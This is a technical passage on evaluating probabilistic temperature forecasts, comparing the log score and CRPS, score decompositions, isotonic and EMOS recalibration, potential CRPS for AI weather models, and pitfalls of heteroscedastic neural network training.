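| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.4 |

On the log score, A would tie with a calibrated forecaster whose errors had a standard deviation of 47 °C. Climatology's errors are only twice as large as A's, so climatology easily beats A. A would have needed to state a spread of at least 0.52 °C to beat climatology on this score. On the CRPS, A would beat climatology even with a stated spread of zero, because the ratio of climatology's errors to A's is 2, which is above the 1.41 limit.

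The difference comes from the squared term in the log score. When A misses by 1 °C, the outcome lies 3.3 stated spreads from the centre, and A's log score is 5.3. When it misses by 2 °C, the log score is 21.9. The CRPS for the same two misses is 0.83 and 1.83 °C, so doubling the miss adds 1 °C to the CRPS and nearly 17 to the log score. A narrow spread lowers the log score through the $\log k$ term, but at $k=0.3$ the reduction is only 1.2, while misses add 5.6 on average.

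### Which way the two scores lean

Suppose two forecasters have equally good central forecasts, but one states half the true spread and the other states double. The CRPS is better for the first and the log score is better for the second. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that the CRPS penalizes doubling the spread more than halving it, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the forecast and the truth differ only in width. The CRPS penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one, added up over all temperatures. This penalty is the same if the forecast and the truth swap places, so stating a spread of 2 °C when the truth is 1 °C is penalized as much as stating 1 °C when the truth is 2 °C. The second error halves the true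 spread, as does stating 0.5 °C when the truth is 1 °C, but its penalty is twice as large because both spreads are twice as large. In the table, the excess over 1 is 0.16 at $k=2$ and 0.08 at $k=0.5$.

Whether the log score favours the wider or the narrower forecast depends on the distribution family. Buchweitz and colleagues showed that the score favours the wider forecast for bell curves and several other common families, favours the narrower forecast for the inverse gamma family, and treats the two errors equally for Cauchy distributions.

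They also looked for these tendencies in real forecasts. Among ten leading teams that forecast weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states, the four with the widest distributions ranked on average two places higher on the log score than on the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher on the CRPS. In a test with 30 climate models, they matched each model's average to the observed one, then inverted its error in spread, so that a model 50% too wide became too narrow by the same factor. Changing forecasts from too wide to too narrow improved the CRPS-based measure for all 30 models, and the reverse change improved the log-based measure for all 30.

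Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, agrees that the log score favours erring towards more uncertainty but finds that the CRPS treats equal errors in either direction the same. The two papers define equal errors differently. Machete adds and subtracts the same amount from the true probabilities, whereas Buchweitz and colleagues multiply and divide the width by the same factor. Under Machete's definition, if the true chance of rain is 80%, forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but the log score averages 0.526 for the first and 0.545 for the second.

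The leanings affect what a forecaster should report when it is unsure of its own reliability. Suppose its best estimate of the spread is 1 °C, but it thinks the true value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 °C. If it has to issue a single bell curve, the best spread to state is 1.46 °C under the log score and 1.15 °C under the CRPS. Both scores favor a spread wider than the best estimate, and the log score favors a considerably wider one than the CRPS does.

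### Is the harsher penalty a virtue?

The case for the log score is that it heavily penalizes overconfidence. A's curve gives a miss of 2 °C a probability of about one in forty billion, but such a miss happens on about one day in twenty. Someone who used that probability to set a safety margin would soon be ruined, so a score that barely penalizes the fault is a poor guide for them. Buchweitz and colleagues cite Benedetti's argument that the threat of an infinite penalty makes forecasters carefully assess every possible event, however unlikely it seems.

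A second argument is about whether a score should depend only on the density at the outcome, as the log score does. This property is called locality. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends it with examples in which the CRPS gives "unfortunate" results for forecasts with two humps. Suppose one forecaster expects either 16 or 24 °C, depending on whether a cold front arrives, and gives each hump half the probability and a spread of 0.5 °C. Another expects 21.5 °C with a spread of 1 °C. The temperature reaches 24 °C. The first forecaster gave that outcome 23 times as much density but has the worse CRPS, 2.06 °C against 1.94 °C. If the two-humped forecast is right, it will have the better CRPS on average, because the CRPS is proper and the days at 16 °C more than make up the difference. Over a small number of days, though, the CRPS can mislead.

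The log score can also identify the right forecaster from fewer cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from a known distribution and compared that distribution with four others estimated from data, each with a different shape. With a million cases, the scores produced the same ranking. With 1,000 cases, only the log score still produced that ranking, because it penalizes outliers heavily, which exposed the distributions with the wrong shape.

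Critics object to those penalties. A's misses exceed 2 °C on about 5% of days, and those days supply 26% of its total squared error but only 14% of its total absolute error. A few outcomes can therefore decide a ranking on the log score. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) describes the score as lacking robustness and notes that Selten called it hypersensitive. Buchweitz and colleagues report Selten's complaint that forecasters must invent tiny probabilities, which can be arbitrary, just to avoid an infinite loss.

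I think this objection is strongest when nobody deliberately chose the tails of the forecast. A's very poor log score depends on how fast a bell curve falls away more than three spreads from its centre. If A had issued a curve with a similar width in the middle but heavier tails (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.3 °C), its log score for a 1 °C miss would have been 2.9 instead of 5.3.

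Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found the same dependence on shape in real temperature forecasts for central Europe. They fitted forecast distributions to past data, once by minimising the log score and once by minimising the CRPS. With bell curves the two fits differed, and at an Alpine site the log-score fit was clearly too wide because a few large misses had stretched it. With Student's $t$ distributions, which allow for large misses, the two fits nearly coincided and calibration improved. Much of the difference between the fits therefore comes from using a distribution of the wrong shape. In simulations where the shape was right, fitting by the log score was slightly more efficient.

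### Bias and other departures from the assumptions

The break-even ratios assume bell-curve misses, no bias and a constant spread. Bias is the easiest to add. If the bias is $b$ times the standard deviation of the misses, the formula in Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, becomes, in the present notation,

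$$\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}\left[\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}\;e^{-b^2/(2(1+k^2))}+\sqrt\pi\,b\left(2\Phi\!\Big(\tfrac{b}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\Big)-1\right)-k\right].$$

With $b=0$ this reduces to the earlier formula. With C's values, $b=1.72$ and $k=1$, it gives C's CRPS of 1.142 °C.

Bias also changes which spread scores best. If the bias is as large as the standard deviation of the misses, the lowest CRPS comes from stating about 1.5 times that standard deviation, because the extra width partly covers the bias. If a user then subtracts the bias, the forecast is about 50% too wide. In the ECMWF newsletter article *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden warn that developers who tune an ensemble on the CRPS of its raw output will drift towards too much spread. They recommend also checking the CRPS after bias correction.

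The same article applies the formula to an upgrade of the centre's forecasting system that made the CRPS for tropical temperatures high in the atmosphere several percent worse. By the formula, 86% of the change came from bias, 14% from larger errors, and almost none from spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 °C, but it was already about as large as the typical error.

Real weather forecasts don't meet the assumptions exactly, but the approximation still works well. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding changes of the continuous ranked probability score*, found that the formula's seasonal averages over large regions were within 10% of the actual CRPS of ECMWF's forecasts, though usually somewhat too high. That error can exceed the 6% gap between A and B, so when forecasts are this close, it is safer to compare their actual scores than to rely on the formula.

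### When uncertainty changes from day to day

So far each forecaster has stated the same spread every day. Real uncertainty varies from day to day, and a forecaster that identifies which days are hard to predict can gain an advantage even over one whose spread is right on average.

Suppose half the days are calm and half are unsettled, and two forecasters issue the same central forecasts. One states the correct spread for each type of day, while the other always states a spread equal to its overall RMSE. The table shows how much the first forecaster's errors could grow on both types of day before the scores tied.

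| True spread on calm and unsettled days (°C) | Break-even ratio, CRPS | Break-even ratio, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.20 | 2.13 |

Knowing each day's spread barely improves the CRPS when the spread varies little, but the gain grows quickly as the days become more different. The log score improves more because it depends on the ratio between stated and true spread, so a given percentage error has the same effect on calm and unsettled days. The CRPS is in degrees, so unsettled days dominate its average. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns about this effect when forecasters average the CRPS over quantities of very different sizes.

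Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021) showed in *Forecast verification: relating deterministic and probabilistic metrics* that, for calibrated bell-curve forecasts, the average CRPS equals the value for a constant spread with the same RMSE, divided by $\sqrt{1+h}$. Here $h$ is the variance of the spread divided by the square of its average. In their turbulence simulation, $h$ reached about 1, which lowers the CRPS by 29%.

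The gain in operational weather forecasts may be much smaller. Leutbecher and Haiden judged that the CRPS is only weakly sensitive to daily changes in ensemble spread. Jewson tested a year of ECMWF temperature forecasts from 2002 for Heathrow and found that distributions built from the ensemble's average alone were as good as those that also used its daily spread. The predictable variation in uncertainty was too small a share of the total to help. The test covered one station, one year and an old forecasting system, so it doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere.

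## Does a higher skill score mean more information or better-stated uncertainty?

B's CRPS skill is 0.45 and A's is 0.41, even though A's errors are smaller. Either B's forecasts contain information about tomorrow's temperature that A's lack, or they only describe the uncertainty better. Splitting the average score into parts shows which. One part is the loss that a forecaster could remove by recalibration, which means adjusting forecasts based on past errors. Another measures how well the forecasts separate warm days from cold ones.

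### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Murphy worked out the original split in 1973 for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on ten days and a 90% chance on ten others. It rains on two of the 10% days and six of the 90% days, so it rains on 40% of days overall. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. Forecasting 40% every day would have scored 0.24, which is slightly better.

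Yet the forecasts clearly carry information, because rain was three times as common on the 90% days. Let $P_k$ be the probabilities the forecaster uses, $n_k$ the number of days with each one, $f_k$ the frequency of rain on those days, $\bar o$ the overall frequency and $N$ the number of days. Murphy's formula is

$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

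Miscalibration is $0.5\times0.1^2+0.5\times0.3^2=0.05$, discrimination is $0.5\times0.2^2+0.5\times0.2^2=0.04$, and uncertainty, which depends only on the weather, is 0.24. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. Murphy called the first two terms reliability and resolution. Many statisticians now call resolution "discrimination", but Murphy used that word for a different attribute in his list of nine.

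Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to read the formula. Replace each forecast with the frequency that actually followed it, so that 10% becomes 20% and 90% becomes 60%, and score the result. The recalibrated forecasts get 0.20. Miscalibration is the drop from 0.25 to 0.20, and discrimination is the gap between 0.20 and the 0.24 of the constant forecast. In general,

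$$\bar S=(\bar S-\bar S_{\text{recal}})-(\bar S_{\text{clim}}-\bar S_{\text{recal}})+\bar S_{\text{clim}},$$

which holds for any score at all, because the extra terms cancel. The work lies in choosing how to recalibrate and what to compare with, and both choices change the answer.

Siegert uses forecasts of European summer temperature for 27 years to show that estimates of miscalibration and discrimination depend on how they are calculated. Forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the one before had a raw Brier score of 0.139. Sorting them into five bins and replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin lowered the score to 0.116, while recalibrating them with a smooth two-parameter curve lowered it only to 0.128. The estimated miscalibration is therefore about twice as large with the bins as with the curve, though the binned estimate probably includes a good deal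 of noise because it divides only 27 summers among five bins. Siegert also split the CRPS of the temperature forecasts. Summers were getting warmer, so a forecast based on the previous summer beat climatology. Using it as the reference instead of climatology cut the discrimination of the same temperature forecasts from 0.079 to 0.043 °C.

### Splitting the CRPS

Recalibrating the rain forecasts was easy because ten days shared each probability, but full distributions rarely repeat. If every day's distribution is different, grouping identical forecasts leaves one day in each group. The recalibrated forecast is then that day's outcome, and its CRPS is zero. Grouping is useless in that case because it counts the whole score as miscalibration.

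Hersbach (2000) got round this for ensembles by looking at the gaps between members. Sort the $m$ members from coldest to warmest each day. The forecast probability in the gap above member $\ell$ is $\ell/m$, so the outcome should fall below that gap about that often. Hersbach's method averages the width of each gap over all days, $\bar g_\ell$, and estimates how often the outcome fell below the gap's midpoint, $\bar o_\ell$, with wide gaps counting for more. Miscalibration is

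$$\sum_\ell \bar g_\ell\left(\frac{\ell}{m}-\bar o_\ell\right)^2,$$

with similar terms for outcomes outside the ensemble. Uncertainty is the CRPS of climatology, and discrimination is whatever remains to make the sum come out right.

That remainder can be negative. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, rescaled here to degrees. An ensemble has two members, 17 and 23 °C, on each of two days, and the observed temperatures are 19 and 21 °C. The CRPS is 1.5 °C, against 0.5 °C for climatology. The outcomes are balanced around the midpoint between the members, so Hersbach's miscalibration is zero and discrimination must be −1.0 °C. But the forecast is the same on both days, so its discrimination should be zero. Its fault is that the members are too far apart. Siegert adds that Hersbach's method never produces a recalibrated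 forecast, so it doesn't show how to fix the ensemble.

Arnold and colleagues return to the recipe of recalibrating and rescoring. Their tool is isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced in 2021. "Isotonic" means order-preserving. For forecasts of a single temperature, it works like this:

1. Choose a threshold, say 20 °C. Mark each day 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if not.
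2. Sort the days from the coldest forecast to the warmest. The marks should tend to go from 1 to 0.
3. Wherever a group of days has a higher average mark than the group just before it, merge the two and give them their joint average. Repeat until the averages never rise.
4. Do the same for every threshold. A day's averages, read across the thresholds, form its recalibrated distribution.

If five days, ordered from coldest to warmest forecast, have marks 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, merging gives 1, ½, ½, ½, ½. The day with the coldest forecast gets a 100% chance of 20 °C or less, and the other four get 50%.

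One distribution is "warmer" than another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to temperatures above that threshold. Henzi and colleagues proved that the recalibrated forecasts have the lowest average CRPS of any set of distributions that keeps the order of the original forecasts. The original forecasts and climatology repeated every day both keep that order, so neither can have a lower average CRPS than the recalibrated forecasts. Miscalibration and discrimination therefore can't be negative. In the two-day example, the recalibrated forecast is climatology, so miscalibration is 1.0 °C and discrimination is zero.

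The estimated miscalibration of a forecast can depend on how its score is decomposed. For one-day-ahead rain at Frankfurt Airport, ECMWF's ensemble had a CRPS of 0.75 mm, against 1.21 mm for climatology. Miscalibration accounted for 0.08 mm of the ensemble's score under a slightly modified Hersbach decomposition and 0.34 mm under the isotonic one, so recalibration could remove about a tenth of the score by the first estimate and nearly half by the second.

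The isotonic version gets no information from pairs of distributions that it can't put in order, and it can't order two normal distributions with different spreads because their cumulative curves always cross. Arnold and colleagues cut the distributions off just beyond the range of the outcomes, so that crossings far out in the tails don't count. For one set of machine-learning forecasts with varying spreads, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more. They suggest using the method on fewer than 100,000 cases because the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. The method doesn't work for the log score because the recalibrated distributions are step functions, which have no density.

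### The four forecasters after recalibration

The skill score follows directly from the split. Since uncertainty is the CRPS of climatology,

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{discrimination}-\text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, propose this ratio as a general version of the $R^2$ reported for regressions. Without the miscalibration term, the ratio gives the skill a forecaster would have after perfect recalibration. For the weather station, uncertainty is 1.128 °C, and the split is as follows.

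| Forecaster | Miscalibration (°C) | Discrimination (°C) | Skill as issued | Skill after recalibration | MAE as issued (°C) | MAE after recalibration (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.564 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.508 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| C | 0.650 | 0.637 | −0.01 | 0.56 | 1.530 | 0.696 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.596 | 1.596 |

Recalibrating A raises its stated spread from 0.3 to 1.0 °C. Its central forecasts, and therefore its MAE, stay the same, but its skill rises to 0.50, above B's. Correcting B's spread from 1.0 to 1.1 °C barely changes its skill. Before recalibration, B's CRPS was 0.042 °C lower than A's. Better calibration gave B a 0.098 °C advantage, which its poorer discrimination reduced by 0.056 °C. B's higher skill score therefore came entirely from better-stated uncertainty, and A's forecasts contained more information.

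C changes most. Subtracting 1.5 °C from every forecast cuts its MAE by more than half and raises its skill from just below zero to 0.56, making it the best of the four on both measures. Its miscalibration came entirely from bias, because its stated spread already matched the scatter of its errors. A high miscalibration term can therefore come from bias or from badly stated uncertainty, and the split alone doesn't show which.

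Correlation ranked C first in the original table, where it seemed the most misleading measure. For these forecasters, the errors left after recalibration have a variance of $4(1-r^2)$, so the recalibrated skill is $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Correlation therefore ranks them in exactly the order of their recalibrated skill. This works because the relationship between forecast and outcome is linear with even scatter, which is only approximately true of real forecasts.

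Discrimination measures the information a forecast contains, which may be less than the forecaster had available. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, constructs a series of numbers that looks like independent draws from a standard bell curve. Someone who always forecasts that bell curve passes the usual calibration tests. But a hidden rule links each number to the one before it, and anyone who knows the rule can forecast the next number far more closely. Comparing the two forecasters on a proper score would reveal the unused information, but recalibration would not.

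Tsyplakov defines calibration relative to a body of information. A forecast is calibrated relative to itself if, for each distribution the forecaster issues, the outcomes on those occasions follow that distribution. The average proper score of such forecasts depends only on their sharpness. Tsyplakov used this result to prove, for this stricter kind of calibration, the 2007 conjecture that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one.

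### Recalibration by regression

Weather centres have recalibrated forecasts for a long time, and the usual method is a regression on past forecasts and observations. Richardson et al. (2015), in *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, describe a version called ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. For two-metre temperature it issues a bell curve with mean and variance

$$\mu=a_1x_{\text{high}}+a_2x_{\text{control}}+a_3\bar x_{\text{ens}},\qquad \sigma^2=b_0+b_1s^2 .$$

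Here $x_{\text{high}}$ is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, $x_{\text{control}}$ is a lower-resolution run from the best estimate of the starting conditions, $\bar x_{\text{ens}}$ is the average of 50 runs from slightly altered conditions, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all 52 forecasts. Temperatures are expressed as departures from the seasonal average, which removes a constant local bias. At each weather station, the five weights are those that gave the lowest average CRPS on the previous 720 days of forecasts and observations, and they are then applied to the new forecast. If the ensemble's spread were exactly right, the fit would give $b_0=0$ and $b_1=1$. If the spread carried no information, $b_1$ would be zero and every day would get the same variance.

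Richardson et al. tested the method on forecasts from 2002 to 2014 at about 4,000 stations. Averaged over the European stations, recalibrated temperature forecasts for day 6 scored about as well as raw forecasts for day 4. The gain was also about two days for cloud cover, more than two for wind, and at least one for rain. ECMWF's raw forecasts typically improve by about a day per decade, so they equate the gain to 10–20 years of model development. Even at day 10, recalibration worsened the temperature score at only four stations. The percentage gain was about the same in 2014 as in 2004, although the raw forecasts had improved.

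The raw forecasts are easy to improve at a single station because a model that divides the world into grid boxes can't represent one valley or one stretch of coast. Not all of the gain is strictly recalibration. Giving the high-resolution run its own weight significantly improved the CRPS, and this weighting adds information that the pooled ensemble doesn't use well.

Much of an AI weather model's lead over a physics-based ensemble can come from calibration. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared the CRPS of temperature forecasts three days ahead with that of ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble. The AI models WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen improved on the raw ensemble by 25% and 17%. The same ensemble adjusted with EMOS, a regression method, improved by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext2's gain.

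*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found a similar effect in the opposite direction. ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble had a considerably better CRPS than the raw ensemble from its AI system, AIFS, at every lead time. Most of that gap came from faults that regression could correct: after the researchers recalibrated both ensembles, only a minor difference remained, and it shrank at longer lead times.

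### Isotonic fits and conformal intervals

Isotonic distributional regression can also produce new forecasts. A forecaster fits it to past data and gives tomorrow's forecast the distribution fitted for similar past forecasts. Unlike EMOS, it doesn't assume a bell curve or need tuning. But it usually takes a single number per day as input, so it doesn't use day-to-day changes in an ensemble's spread.

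The calibration of isotonic distributional regression on new data is a little odd. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, fitted the method to wind forecasts from an AI model and tested it on a different year. The PIT values piled up at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, because every probability in the fit is a count of days divided by the size of a merged group, and such ratios equal 1/2 far more often than 17/39. Researchers had missed the spikes because they usually draw PIT histograms with 10 to 20 bars, which hide them. Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes but introduced other departures from calibration, and it barely changed the CRPS, from 0.4397 to 0.4395.

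Conformal prediction produces intervals with a guaranteed probability of containing the outcome. To get a 90% interval, a forecaster sets aside, say, 99 past days that weren't used to build the model, finds the 90th smallest absolute error on those days, and extends the interval that far on either side of tomorrow's central forecast. If tomorrow's absolute error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than that distance. This is true even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor.

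For A, this gives intervals of about ±1.6 °C instead of ±0.49 °C. For C, the intervals are about ±2.6 °C because every error includes the warm bias. C's intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but removing the bias first would give the same coverage with ±1.4 °C. A coverage guarantee therefore isn't enough to show that a forecaster has recalibrated well.

Arnold and colleagues compared a conformal method that produces full distributions with six alternatives on eight machine-learning datasets. Conformal and isotonic distributions were generally well calibrated and often had the best CRPS. Monte Carlo dropout, which gets its spread by randomly switching off parts of a neural network, discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. On rain forecasts for four European cities, methods that assume a fixed distribution shape, such as EMOS, discriminated better than more flexible methods but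 were less well calibrated.

Recalibration can't add information, but it can destroy it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that adjusting a forecast afterwards can improve only its miscalibration term, because the adjustment uses only the forecast itself. Binning can lose information because it gives every forecast in a bin the same probability, and a single bin turns any forecaster into D. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) warns from a case study of image classifiers that focusing on calibration error alone can hide a drastic decline in overall performance. In that study, isotonic regression gave better overall results than binning.

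### Potential CRPS

If recalibration can reorder forecasters, a fair comparison might recalibrate all of them in the same way before scoring. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models that give a single number. AI weather models are often trained to minimise squared error, so ranking by RMSE may favour them over physics-based models, which are not trained on a particular error measure.

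The potential CRPS is the average CRPS of the distributions that isotonic distributional regression fits to one model's forecasts and the outcomes for one variable, place and lead time. Lower is better. It is zero only if the outcome never falls as the forecast rises and equal forecasts are always followed by equal outcomes. It can't exceed the CRPS of climatology. Since the fit uses only the order of the forecasts, adding 1.5 °C to all of them or doubling them doesn't change the potential CRPS. Among the four weather-station forecasters, C would rank first, then A, B and D.

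A simulation in the same paper shows what the measure leaves out. It drew 10,000 "weather states" and, for each one, an outcome from a skewed distribution that depended on the state. Of four imaginary models, one reported the state itself, and the others reported the mean, median and 90th percentile of the outcome given the state.

| What the model reported | RMSE | MAE | Correlation | Potential CRPS |
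|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 0.641 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| 90% point | 12.46 | 9.79 | 0.647 | 3.52 |

These outputs carry the same information, because anyone who knew which model produced each one could convert it into any of the others. But their MAE varies by a factor of almost two. Their correlations are nearly the same, and differ only because the conversions aren't linear.

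Gneiting and colleagues then applied the measure to 2020 forecasts from two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and from ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. When all three started from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat the physics-based model on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature. GraphCast's lead is therefore unlikely to be just a side effect of scoring by squared error. When the models started from different estimates of the current weather, however, the temperature rankings depended on which estimate the researchers treated as the truth.

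*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to extremes by counting only the part of the CRPS beyond a threshold. The AI models GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed between thresholds, even for record-breaking values.

### What a model could do and what it delivers

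The potential CRPS scores forecasts after recalibrating them on the same outcomes, so no forecaster could have issued the recalibrated distributions in advance. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses an isotonic fit to split a Brier score and calls the fit "descriptive, not a deployed correction".

The size of this advantage depends on the amount of data. Consider a worthless forecaster whose numbers have nothing to do with the weather. With only two days, the outcomes fall in the same order as the forecasts half the time, and the fit is then perfect. The rest of the time it equals climatology, so the average potential skill is 0.5. For $n$ days with distinct forecasts, the average works out at

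$$\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n-1}.$$

This is 0.11 for 27 days and 0.008 for the roughly 730 forecasts at each location in the weather comparison. A forecaster with real information usually gains more than this from the in-sample fit, because the fitted curve has more steps and so can fit more of the noise. Gneiting and colleagues accept that the measure is slightly optimistic, but argue that this may be offset because weather centres use more sophisticated methods than an isotonic fit. They checked this by comparing the potential CRPS of ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with the actual CRPS of its operational ensemble. The two agreed closely, although the potential CRPS was somewhat too low one day ahead and too high seven and ten days ahead.

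The same optimism can distort the split. In an insurance-pricing example with a miscalibration of 1.23, *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) shows that an isotonic fit to the test data gives 0.99 by one formula and 1.26 by another, though the formulas agree when data are unlimited. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recommends recalibrating with a straight line for statistical tests, because flexible fits adapt to noise and bias the components. However, a straight line misses nonlinear miscalibration.

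Potential and delivered scores can also rank models differently. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compared HRRR, a physics-based US model, with a version of GraphCast, and the potential CRPS sometimes reversed their ranking under the ordinary scores. Someone who uses the raw output should go by the ordinary score, but the potential score matters more to someone who will recalibrate the output with past data.

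Recalibration often improves skill on new data. The ECMWF study fitted its regressions only to days before each forecast, so users could have had its two-day gain at the time. *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Biegert, Koster and Lerch, 2026) found that recalibrated single forecasts from AI and physics-based models could outperform ECMWF's ensemble up to a week ahead for some variables. The results varied with the variable, the lead time, the model and the recalibration method.

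All these methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Suppose C's developers upgrade its model and the warm bias disappears, but users keep subtracting 1.5 °C. The forecasts are now 1.5 °C too cold and their skill is back to −0.01, whereas uncorrected forecasts would have scored 0.56. The correction helps only while the warm bias is above 0.75 °C. A conformal interval would also lose its guarantee after the upgrade, because the new model's errors are no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones.

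Richardson et al. saw signs of this in practice. In some periods, recalibration made a growing number of rain and cloud forecasts worse. The regressions were fitted to about five years of past forecasts, which included several model upgrades. The researchers suspected the upgrades were the cause but couldn't confirm it. One remedy is to run the current model on old weather. ECMWF already did so once a week for the same date in each of the previous 20 years, and regressions fitted to these "reforecasts" always match the model in use. In a test on the winter of 2013–14, they performed as well as regressions fitted to recent operational forecasts. But each reforecast had only five ensemble members, too few to estimate the spread well, so the test may have understated the benefit of using reforecasts.

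## Why can learning to state uncertainty make a model's central forecast worse?

Recalibrating forecaster A changed its stated spread but not its central forecasts. Many machine-learning models learn both at once, and learning one can interfere with learning the other. The usual design, which Nix and Weigend introduced in 1994, is a neural network that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ (the square of the spread) for each case. Developers train it to minimise the average log score of the bell curves that these numbers describe. Although the log score is proper, the network can end up with a worse mean than one trained on squared error alone.

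### How a stated variance weakens the pull of a hard case

Apart from a constant, the log score for one case is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if an output changed, and adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the score. The gradients for the two outputs are

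$$\text{mean: }\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance: }\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

The gradient for the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared miss, so training moves the stated variance towards the typical squared miss. The gradient for the mean is the gradient of half the squared error, $\mu-y$, divided by the stated variance. A case the network treats as uncertain therefore has less influence on the mean.

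Suppose that partway through training a network misses a clear day by 0.5 °C and a foggy day by 4 °C, and its stated variances equal the squared misses, 0.25 and 16. Under squared error, the foggy day pulls on the mean eight times as hard as the clear day. Under the log score, each pull is the miss divided by the variance, which gives 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the clear day and 4/16 = 0.25 for the foggy day, so the clear day pulls eight times as hard. If the clear day's miss then shrinks to 0.25 °C and its variance follows, its pull rises to 4. The foggy day's mean stays poor, and its large miss keeps its variance high.

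The same weights produce every forecast, so a change that helps on foggy days may hurt on clear ones. For example, suppose a simple model corrects a raw forecast that is right on average on clear days and 4 °C too warm on foggy days, with random scatter of 0.5 °C on both, and half the days are foggy. The model must subtract the same correction $c$ every day, but it can state a different spread for each kind of day.

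| Trained on | Best correction (°C) | RMSE (°C) | MAE (°C) | Log score | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 1.23 |
| Log score | 0.06 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.33 |

Both rows use the spreads that give the best log score for their correction. Training on the log score fits the correction almost entirely to the clear days. The average miss on foggy days is then 62 times that on clear days, but the variance is also 62 times as large, so the two groups pull the correction equally in opposite directions. A correction of 3.94 °C, which fits the foggy days instead, scores equally well. The log score improves, but the RMSE gets 37% worse and the CRPS also gets worse.

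### The sine-wave failure

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear account of the problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise differs from case to case.) They trained networks on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. A network trained on the log score had fitted only part of the curve after ten million updates, and it predicted a large uncertainty over the rest. The failure persisted across optimisers, training settings and network designs.

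The network first fitted roughly the best straight line through the wave and set its variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line cancelled, so there was little gradient to move the mean away from it. Once one stretch of the curve began to fit, the variance there fell and that stretch gained more influence on training, which Seitzer and colleagues call "rich get richer". They show that dividing the errors by the variance is equivalent to sampling poorly fitted points less often during training. For points in the poorly fitted region, the effective chance of being sampled fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

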